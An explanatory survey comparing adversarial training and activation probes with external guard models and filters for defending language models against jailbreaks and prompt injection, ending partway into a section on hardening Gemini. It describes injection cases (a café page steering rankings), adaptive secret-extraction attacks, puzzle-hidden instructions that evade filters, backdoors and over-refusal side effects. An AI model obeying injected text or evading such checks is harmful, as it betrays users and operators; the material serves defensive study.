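# Adversarial training and attack detection inside language models, compared with outside filtering

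## Adversarial inputs and the places where a defence can act

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. An adversarial input is text written to make such a model behave in a way its developer or user did not intend. Developers can defend against these inputs inside the model, by training it to resist attacks or by checking the numbers it computes for signs of an attack. They can also use a filter outside the model, which receives only the text going in and out.

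Jailbreaks and prompt injections are the two main kinds of adversarial input, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil using a school homework helper that is meant to give hints but not answers might get the solution to question 4 by asking for a short story in which a teacher reads it out. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an assistant which of three cafés has the best reviews, and the assistant might put one first because that café's page contains a line telling AI systems to do so.

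Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper primer of November 2026, traces jailbreaks to a tension between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse some of them. The refusals may not cover every way of framing a request. Prompt injection has more to do with how the model itself works. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency lists three defences, which are detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking for the model which text is data. It regards all three as ways of overlaying the distinction on a technology that lacks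 it. It also thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed in the way that programmers can fix SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's typed text as a command.

The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do. A jailbroken chatbot produces forbidden text, while an agent (a model that can also operate tools such as a browser or a mailbox) may take actions. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

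### From request to reply

The café question passes through several stages, and each offers a defender something different to work with.

The user's app sends the question to a gateway, the server that passes requests to the model. The operator's software adds the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and later the text of the café pages. Everything is still ordinary text, and a filter here can block the request, rewrite it or let it through.

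Next, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The system prompt, the question and the café pages now form one sequence. A developer can put markers around the pages to show that they are data, but the markers are also tokens, and only training makes the model treat the marked text as data.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the numbers for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A probe is a small classifier trained on them, and the simplest version, a linear probe, computes

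$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The model's own weights stay as they were.

A probe of this kind gives one score per token, so the defender has to choose how to combine the scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which surveys the practices of the Forum's members, lists averaging over all tokens, taking the highest score and concentrating on the critical parts of a reply. It notes that this choice, like the choice of layer, affects accuracy. In a long document like the café page, one injected line barely moves the average. The maximum would catch it, but a single odd token in a harmless document can also push the maximum over the threshold.

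After the last layer, the model assigns a score $z_v$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next one. A defence can read the probabilities, for instance to measure how improbable the input text was, or it can change them. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes defences that inspect the next-token probabilities for unsafe drift and raise the scores of words that begin a refusal. It also describes detectors that use gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's weights would change its fit to a given text. The model doesn't compute gradients in ordinary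 use, so a gradient detector has to run an extra computation backwards through the layers.

Finally, the reply passes back through the gateway, where a text filter can check it even while the model is still writing. If the model is an agent, its output may be a tool call, such as a command to send an email, and a defence can stop the call before it runs. Both kinds of defence can act at this stage. Kumari reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers examine prompts and replies, and that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor activations while the model generates and can interrupt a reply or block a tool call.

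Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it behaves correctly when attacked. It takes place before any request arrives and changes the weights that every layer uses, so it has no single place in this sequence.

### Three tasks that one phrase can cover

"Adversarial-training detection" is not an established term, and it could reasonably mean adversarial training, attack detection or tamper detection.

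Adversarial training produces a new set of weights but usually does not alert anyone to an attack. If the hardened assistant ignores the injected line and ranks the cafés on their reviews, nobody learns that the line was there. The Frontier Model Forum describes the procedure as a loop in which people and automated systems search for failures, developers add fixes to the training, and the search begins again. It calls the result a "baseline defense" but concedes that the loop can become a cat-and-mouse game and may fail against some novel attacks.

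Attack detection judges whether an input is an attack without changing the model. Detection alone does not stop an attack, so the operator also needs a rule for how to respond. The Forum's list of responses includes blocking or modifying the reply, ending the session, calling in a human reviewer and, in severe cases, informing the police.

Tamper detection checks whether someone has altered a model, for example by training a backdoor into it (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input) or by removing its refusals. The Forum cites research in which further training on only a few dozen harmful examples undid a model's safety training. It suggests that companies that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) compare its safety and capabilities before and after. This comparison requires the earlier version, which someone who downloads a model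 from a stranger does not have.

Read literally, the phrase refers to a narrow form of tamper detection, in which a test checks whether a model has undergone adversarial training. Such training is usually protective, so it would be an odd reason to raise an alarm. Hardening and sabotage both change the weights, though, so a test that only detects a change can't tell them apart.

Part of the confusion may come from how attacks are classified. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction between data and model, and its data-to-model class includes jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and training-data poisoning. A defender needs to keep these apart, although grouping them is sensible for classifying attacks, since in all three bad data makes a model misbehave. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the evidence for it is in the input and in what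 the model computes from it. Evidence of poisoning or harmful fine-tuning is in the model and may be present even when every input is innocent. The same tool, such as a probe, can be used to detect both kinds of attack, but a good result on one task is not evidence about the other.

### Model-level defences and proxy-level filters

A model-level defence changes the model's weights or reads its internal computation. A proxy-level filter is a separate component between the user and the model that judges or alters the text going in or out. This difference affects what information the defence has, who can install it and what updating it requires.

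A proxy-level filter may be a list of forbidden patterns or another language model (a guard model). It has access only to text, and must predict from that text what the protected model will do with it. But nearly anyone can install one, including a company that rents access to a model whose internals it cannot see. Wong and colleagues point out that such defences work with any model and are practical to update as attacks change. Updating one means adding a rule, giving the guard model a new instruction or retraining the filter, while the protected model stays unchanged.

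Reading activations requires access to the running model. The developer has that access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, on their own machines. A customer who reaches a closed model over the internet gets text back, perhaps with a few output probabilities, and cannot add a probe. Whoever does have access gets two advantages, in the Frontier Model Forum's account. Probes add little computing cost or delay, and they can potentially pick up a problem in the internal state when the text looks harmless. (The first advantage is easy to explain, since the model has to compute its activations anyway.)

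The two kinds of model-level defence need different work to update. The Forum says that developers generally need to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, though they can often do so quickly. A probe's weights $w$ pick out a pattern in one particular model's activations, and the next version may not use the same numbers for the same thing. To update an adversarially trained model, developers must train it again and then test that the new version hasn't lost abilities or begun to refuse harmless requests.

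Published taxonomies draw these lines differently:

- The Frontier Model Forum groups by function. Probes share a category with text classifiers because both detect things, and adversarial training falls under the shaping of behaviour.
- Wong and colleagues group mostly by stage and separate prompt-level, model-level and training-time defences. Detectors that measure how improbable a prompt is count as prompt-level in their scheme, and gradient detectors as model-level. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training, appears under both model-level and training-time.
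- Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, start from the attacker. The OECD's summary says that they organise attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and pair each category with mitigations.

Companies' own descriptions can leave it unclear whether a classifier reads text, activations or both. For example, Anthropic describes the safety classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as AI systems that "accompany the model" and detect and block dangerous uses, which could fit any of these designs.

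In such cases, the classification depends on what the detector needs access to. A detector is model-level if it needs the protected model's probabilities, gradients or activations, even if it runs as a separate program. One that needs only text is proxy-level, even if the model's developer built it and runs it on the same machine as the model. For example, a check on how improbable a prompt is would be model-level if the protected model supplies the probabilities, and proxy-level if a second, smaller model at the gateway supplies them.

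### Counting a detector's errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks that it fails to flag. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the detector flags an input. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs.

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how rare attacks are, so an operator can't calculate it from the miss rate and false positive rate alone. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, a detector with a 10% miss rate catches 90 of them. The false positive rate determines how many of the 999,900 harmless requests it also flags, and these false alarms can far outnumber the 90 correct flags.

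| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99 flags in 100 here fall on innocent people. For even half of its flags to be correct, the detector can flag only about one harmless request in 11,000. Having 15% of flags correct is good enough if a flag only sends the request to a second, more careful check, since 590 flags in a million requests is a light load, but it is far too low if a flag closes the user's account.

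Research papers often report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this also means it can hide the problem in the table. If a detector scores 1% of harmless inputs above every attack and the other 99% below every attack, its AUC is 0.99. Yet to catch even one attack, the operator must set the threshold low enough to flag that 1%, which is 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

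The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get the behaviour the attacker wants. It can be measured on a bare model or on a model with all its defences running. It differs from the miss rate because the model may refuse an attack that the detector missed. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks, and 20% succeed against the model on its own. If the two failures are independent, 2% of attacks succeed against the detector and model together. That figure rises to 10% if every attack the detector misses also succeeds against the model.

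An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in safety testing, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For chemical misuse, the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, which is 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.943^{15}$, or nearly 60%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers can learn from their failures, and some requests may be harder to unlock than others. For prompt injection, the tracker instead gives the chance of a break within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 2.3% for the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, to 94.3% for the worst, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5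 Super VL.

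## Filters outside the model

Several kinds of filter could protect the café assistant. A guard model could judge whether the café's page contains an attack. A cleaner could delete the injected line and pass on the rest of the page. A fixed rule could check the assistant's reply before the user sees it.

None of these filters needs access to the model, so the same filter can protect any model and stay in place when the company switches to another. An attacker who gets the model to misbehave still has to get past a separate component. Updating the filter doesn't change the model, so a security fix can't make the model worse at its ordinary work. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, counts this as an advantage over defences that tune the model. Even developers with full access to a model use outside classifiers. Anthropic has combined one with a probe, and Google has used prompted Gemini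 models as classifiers for cyber misuse.

### Guard models

A guard model reads the user's prompt, or the prompt and the reply together, and software turns its output into a verdict of safe or unsafe. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks and guard models, lists the rules for several of them. Llama Guard 3 writes out a label, "safe" or "unsafe". With ShieldGemma, the software compares the probabilities of two possible next tokens and treats the prompt as unsafe if

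$$P(\text{Yes}) > P(\text{No}).$$

These probabilities come from the guard model, so ShieldGemma is still a proxy-level filter.

Guard models range widely in size. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, a paper from a company that sells AI security, describe classifiers with about 400 million parameters that run quickly on ordinary processors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), it labels text by reasoning from a written policy that the operator supplies, so a school could add a rule about homework answers by writing a paragraph. Such a change takes hours rather than weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. However, OpenAI concedes in *Technical report Research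 Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the model can need a lot of time and computing power.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, some of them disguised by one of ten attack strategies. They report F1 scores, which combine precision with recall (1 minus the miss rate):

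$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

PolyGuard-8B scored highest on prompts, at 91.2%, while the first version of Llama Guard scored 39.9%. Most guards did worse on the models' final replies, where the best score was 86.1%, and worst on reasoning traces, the steps that some models write out before they answer. A trace can contain dangerous detail even when the final reply is a refusal.

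An F1 score of 91% makes a guard look better than it would be in use, because 57% of the prompts in this test were unsafe. A guard with 91% precision and 91% recall on that mix would flag about 12% of the harmless prompts. With 100 attacks in a million requests, as in the earlier example, it would catch 91 of them and raise about 120,000 false alarms. PolyGuard's real error rates may be split differently, but a high F1 score on a test that is about half attacks doesn't rule out this many false alarms.

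Dangerous-sounding words are one source of false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard, a widely used guard model, correctly classified only 77% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Some guards also became more likely to flag harmless text as the number of words typical of prompt injections increased. The paper's own guard model raised no false alarms on that test, so the problem isn't inherent in guard models.

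Guard models can also fail on attacks unlike those in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models' scores on 1,300 prompts from public test sets with their scores on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The paper suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts. The new set is small, but a drop of 57 points is too large to be due to chance. The new prompts may also be harder for reasons other than being new.

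Extra text around a request can also change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to a guard's input, as happens when an assistant looks things up, and some verdicts on harmless requests changed. Most of these changes corrected a false alarm, but about a third replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

### Removing injected instructions

A guard model that blocks the café page may leave the user without an answer. DataFilter is a cleaner designed to delete the injected line and keep the rest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to protect closed commercial models.

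The simplest cleaner would delete every sentence that gives an order. An early version of DataFilter, which did not see the user's request, did roughly this. It stopped every attack on one benchmark but also removed harmless instructions. For example, if a user asked for a summary of an email containing a to-do list, such a filter could delete the tasks that the summary should include.

The finished filter therefore receives both the user's request $u$ and the untrusted data $x$, and writes out a cleaned copy of the data. Its training minimises

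$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the filter's weights and $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the data without the injection. The loss is low when the filter assigns a high probability to the correct cleaned text. In the café example, $u$ is the question about reviews, $x$ is the page with the injected line, and $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the same page without it.

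Wang and colleagues trained their filter from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using about 19,000 samples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. They included each sample once clean, to teach the filter to copy harmless data unchanged, and three more times with a simulated injection. The injections appeared at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. They also cut the harmless text short in some samples, because early versions of the filter tended to invent endings for incomplete text. None of the samples involved an agent using tools.

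The filter still worked in tests on agents. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent uses tools to carry out 97 tasks, while attackers inject instructions into the tools' output to make it take a harmful action. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the protected model. Prompt Guard and DataSentinel are detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and PromptArmor is another cleaner, which uses GPT-4.1 to find the injection.

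| Defence | Highest success rate among four attacks | Tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

DataSentinel's false alarms stopped the agent from finishing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do. DataFilter lowered the task completion rate by only two points. It cut the average attack success rate across three benchmarks from over 40% to 2.2%, and it added less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent per task.

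All these attacks came from fixed lists, but the team also tried an adaptive attacker, in which a strong language model kept revising the injection with knowledge of the system and its defence. It succeeded in 83% of cases against DataFilter, compared with 93% against PromptArmor and 100% with no defence. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker with that much knowledge unrealistic but useful as a worst case. Some of the injections that got through looked like a necessary step in the user's own task. These are hard for any cleaner to remove because they resemble text it must keep. DataFilter is also a language model that reads untrusted text, so it is open to the same kind of attack as the model it protects.

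The design also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, so it does not defend against jailbreaks. It works poorly when the request is very long, and the developer may then have to pick out the short question the user actually asked.

Wang and colleagues think that making the model itself robust is the more promising long-term aim. If training could make a model ignore injected instructions, every agent that used it would be protected without its developers installing anything. They also accept that the strongest model-level defences might protect better than DataFilter. However, they argue that robust models are hard to train without losing utility, and that companies competing on benchmark scores are unwilling to accept the loss. At the time of writing, they found no major provider offering a robust model. They therefore propose DataFilter as a practical measure for the short and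 medium term.

### A fixed rule on the output

A fixed rule is much simpler than a guard model or a cleaner. For example, if a developer has put a password in the system prompt, ordinary software can search each reply for the password and block any reply that contains it. Because the rule only compares strings, no wording can make it let through a reply that contains the password.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of rule against an attacker that learned from its failures. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets and switched off its built-in safety filters. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract the secrets, sending ten attacks per round and using the replies to plan the next round. The paper calls this prompt injection, but in the terms used here it is closer to a jailbreak,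 because the attacker is the user.

The nine configurations included one with no defence, one with every defence and one with every defence except the output filter. The team scored each leak from 0 to 1, with each secret worth 0.3, and tested most of the defences until a single reply scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input check: fixed patterns and a classifier | 39 |
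| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | not reached in 500 |
| All defences combined | not reached in 500 |

Short tests gave little warning of these failures. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the leak rate was 0.4% (one attack in 250) over the first 25 rounds, and the worst leak scored only 0.05. Over 277 rounds, the leak rate rose to 3.8% and the worst leak scored 0.95.

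Deep and colleagues then tested the output filter in three more runs of 5,000 attacks each and found no leaks. Three runs with all the defences combined also produced none. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for all six runs, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.) When the team removed the output filter from the combined defences, the remaining defences limited the damage but did not prevent it. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, though none scored above 0.1.

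The filter's perfect record is evidence only that it stops verbatim leaks. The filter blocked replies containing exact pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring also relied on exact matches with the secrets and the prompt's wording. A reply that gave away a secret in encoded or reworded form could pass the filter and go uncounted, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also describes attacks that revealed information about a secret through changes in the model's refusals, without the secret appearing in any reply. Stopping verbatim leaks is still useful, since those were the leaks that broke the other defences.

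The paper concludes that security has to be enforced outside the model. Its results only partly support this. The input check was also outside the model, and it was the first defence in the table to fail. The defences that relied on the model only added text to the prompt. None changed the model's weights or read its activations, so the experiment provides little evidence about adversarial training or probes. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing of the kind the paper recommends.

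An output rule of this kind works because the developer knows the secret strings in advance, so the rule can block any reply that contains one of them. Harmful content can't be listed this way, because dangerous instructions can be worded in any number of ways and a safety leaflet may share most of their words. A filter for such content has to judge meaning, so it can make the same errors as guard models.

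Even a perfect filter would miss some attacks if it checked only the reply. If an injected line makes the café assistant rank a café first, its answer may match, word for word, the answer it would give if that café really had the best reviews.

Keeping passwords away from the model protects them better than any filter, because a model can't reveal a password it never receives. Deep and colleagues advise developers to leave secrets out of prompts and have a separate service use the secrets when the model needs something done.

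### The theorem of Ball and colleagues

Better filters may not prevent these failures. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no filter that runs much faster than the model is guaranteed to work for every possible model.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. Multiply two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$. Then choose a number $r$ and compute

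$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else must do $t$ squarings in a row, starting from $r$. Extra processors don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

In the proof, the solution $s$ is the key to a hidden harmful instruction. The attacker can create the puzzle quickly and hide it in a prompt that looks like ordinary text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the instruction and follow it. A filter with much less time can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let both through or block harmless prompts too.

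The formal theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Solving this kind of puzzle really does require many steps in sequence. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle among them.
- The filter must accept most harmless prompts, since blocking everything would be trivial.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.

The last assumption is that the filter has much less computing power than the model. For a model that can spend about $t$ steps per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^\varepsilon$, for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, a model that can spend a trillion steps per token would correspond to a filter that takes well under a million, so the theorem wouldn't cover a filter only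 ten times faster than the model.

Ball and colleagues defend the gap in power between filter and model by asking why anyone with a trusted filter as powerful as the model would still need the model, and who would check that the filter itself was safe. But operators sometimes use filters of similar size to the model. In the DataFilter tests, one of the protected models was the Llama model from which the team had built the filter. Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker can use.

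The theorem also concerns a model that the researchers designed for the purpose. Given any ordinary model, they show how to build another that behaves the same on nearly all harmless prompts but also looks for puzzles and obeys any instructions it finds inside them. They accept that this behaviour may be "contrived", but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract. That is a reason to take the result seriously as a warning, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model will solve such puzzles unasked. The theorem also doesn't measure how often real attacks get past real filters.

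An operator can also filter the model's outputs as well as its prompts. Once the constructed model has recovered the hidden instruction, it answers almost exactly as the original model would have answered that instruction in plain text, so an output filter could still catch the answer if its harm is easy to recognise.

In a separate theorem, Ball and colleagues show that some kinds of harm could be impossible for output filters to detect in practice, even if the filters run for longer than the model. To prove it, they construct a model and a standard of harm under which a puzzle hidden in a reply determines whether the reply is harmful. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a filter would struggle to recognise, say, instructions for making a known poison. Another result extends the argument to filters that edit prompts, as cleaners do, but only if a suitable hidden watermark can survive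 the edits.

The paper concludes that safety can't come from filters without access to a model's internals. Its theorems rule out a general guarantee from fast outside filters, but they don't prove that access to the internals would be enough. Access might still help, because the constructed model has to unlock the hidden instruction to follow it, so a defence that reads the model's activations might find what an outside filter can't compute in time.

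## Adversarial training and the hardening of Gemini against injected instructions

A developer who controls a model's weights can train the model itself to resist attacks, an option that outside filters don't offer. Researchers first developed this method, called adversarial training, to keep small changes to a picture from fooling image classifiers. It took longer to work for language models, mainly because searching for text attacks takes a lot of computation.

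### The objective and one round of training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make its average error on a set of examples small. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, give the standard form:

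$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $D$ is the training data, and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct output $y$. In the café example, $x$ is the user's question together with the café pages, $y$ is an honest ranking, and $\delta$ is the injected line. $T(x)$ is the set of all changes the attacker is allowed to make. The inner maximization finds the injected line that moves the current model's output furthest from $y$, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that distance.

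The training covers only what $T(x)$ includes. If $T(x)$ includes only injected lines at the bottom of a page, the model gets no practice with lines at the top. Developers also cannot compute the maximum in practice, so they use the strongest attack that a search can find in reasonable time. The training therefore gives no guarantee against an attack that the search missed.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, describe a simple version of the procedure. One of their tasks was to classify emails as spam or not spam, while an automated attacker added a short string of tokens to the end of each email. A training round went as follows:

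1. The team attacked a random sample of the training emails, tuning each attack against the current model, and added 200 attacked emails to a pool.
2. They drew 1,000 emails from the pool and from the clean training set. In the first round 200 of these were attacked emails, and from the fourth round on 800 were.
3. They trained the model on this mixture with the correct labels, then saved a copy for testing.
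4. They started the next round, with attacks tuned against the new weights.

The training data includes clean emails because a model trained only on attacks loses the ability to do its original task, as Gleave, one of the study's co-authors, explains in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024). The team also had to strengthen the attack from 8 search steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in later rounds. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

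### Training on perturbed embeddings

The first step of each round takes a lot of computation. With images, a program can compute how slightly brightening each pixel would change the model's error, then adjust all the pixels at once to increase that error. Text doesn't allow slight changes, because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. There are also too many possible strings to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, an attacker who controls ten tokens has about $6 \times 10^{44}$ strings to choose from.

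An earlier method, R2D2, searched for attacks in text. Xhonneux and colleagues credit it as the first adversarial training to make language models more robust against a range of attacks. To find one attack, R2D2 ran the model forwards 2,565 times and backwards 5 times. A single update of the weights took 26 minutes on one A100, a processor common in AI research.

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over text by attacking the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before the first layer, and unlike the token itself, it can change by a small amount. For a prompt with tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and embeddings $E(v_i)$, the attacked input is

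$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n \qquad \text{with } \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. Finding the perturbation took ten forward and ten backward passes, and a weight update took 3.2 seconds.

Most of these attacks can't be written as text, because the perturbed embeddings don't match any real token. The paper therefore had to test whether a model that resists them also resists text attacks.

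Its first algorithm, CAT, minimises a loss with three parts:

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that makes the harmful reply $\hat{y}$ most likely. The first term rewards the model for giving the refusal $y$ under attack, and the second penalises it for the harmful reply. The refusal was always the same short apology. The third term uses ordinary conversations, with prompt $x'$ and good reply $y'$, to keep the model useful. Without it, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. The second algorithm, CAPO, drops the ordinary conversations and instead compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages it from drifting far. Training with R2D2 took 299 times as many passes through the model as training with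 CAPO.

The table shows the results for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The team ran each attack on 40 harmful requests.

| Measure | Original | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: automated search for added text | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Attack success: automatically evolved prompts | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Attack success: a second model rewriting the request | 40% | 40% | 0% |
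| Harmless requests answered | 97.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Conversation benchmark, out of 100 | 81.4 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

So robustness did carry over from embeddings to text, but unevenly. CAT did nothing to protect this model against the rewriting attack, and after CAT training the model refused about a third of harmless requests. CAPO stopped every attack on this model, but not on every model. After CAPO training, the automated search still succeeded in 17.5% of cases on Gemma and 20% on Mistral.

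The attacks themselves seem to improve robustness, because Gemma gained none from the same fine-tuning without them. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to text attacks. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, so it is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Some of the apparent robustness in earlier work came from a shortcut. The harmful requests in the usual training sets are mostly commands such as "Tell me how to...", so a model can learn to refuse commands regardless of their content. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite phrasing also got harmful requests past it. It answered only 42.5% of harmless requests worded as commands. Standard benchmarks had missed this because they usually leave out the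 markers that a chat application puts around a user's message, and the model refused far less without them. Measuring safety with the markers and usefulness without them therefore doesn't show whether a model is both safe and useful under the same conditions.

The largest models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the team trained only a small set of added weights in each. The results show that the low-compute method works, but not how well it would work on a frontier model.

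### Latent adversarial training and circuit breaking

Two other methods from 2024 act on activations, which are further inside the model than embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations of a hidden layer and trains the model to produce the right output anyway. One perturbation can represent many inputs, including attacks that nobody has written yet. The original perturbation made the model's output as wrong as possible, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues designed theirs to produce a particular harmful reply. They report that in some cases the method made a text-generating model more likely to forget the triggers of a backdoor.

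Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced the same year, doesn't search for attacks at all. It trains the model on two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary. On the harmful text, the training pushes the activations away from the direction they had in the original model, by minimising

$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(h_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{new}})\big).$$

On the ordinary text, the method penalises any distance between the old and new activations. If a jailbreak later gets the model to start a harmful reply, the activations needed to continue it are missing, and the text tends to become incoherent. The method therefore targets the harmful output, regardless of how the attacker elicited it. This makes it a natural defence against jailbreaks but a poor one for the café assistant, whose manipulated answer contains nothing harmful to recognise.

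### Hardening Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models is the main published case of a large developer training a commercial model against prompt injection. Gemini can call tools that read a user's data, and an attacker can write some of the text those tools return, such as an email from a stranger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an attacker who controls only that text, not the user's request. In the test scenarios, the attacker tried to make Gemini send out private details from the user's conversation.

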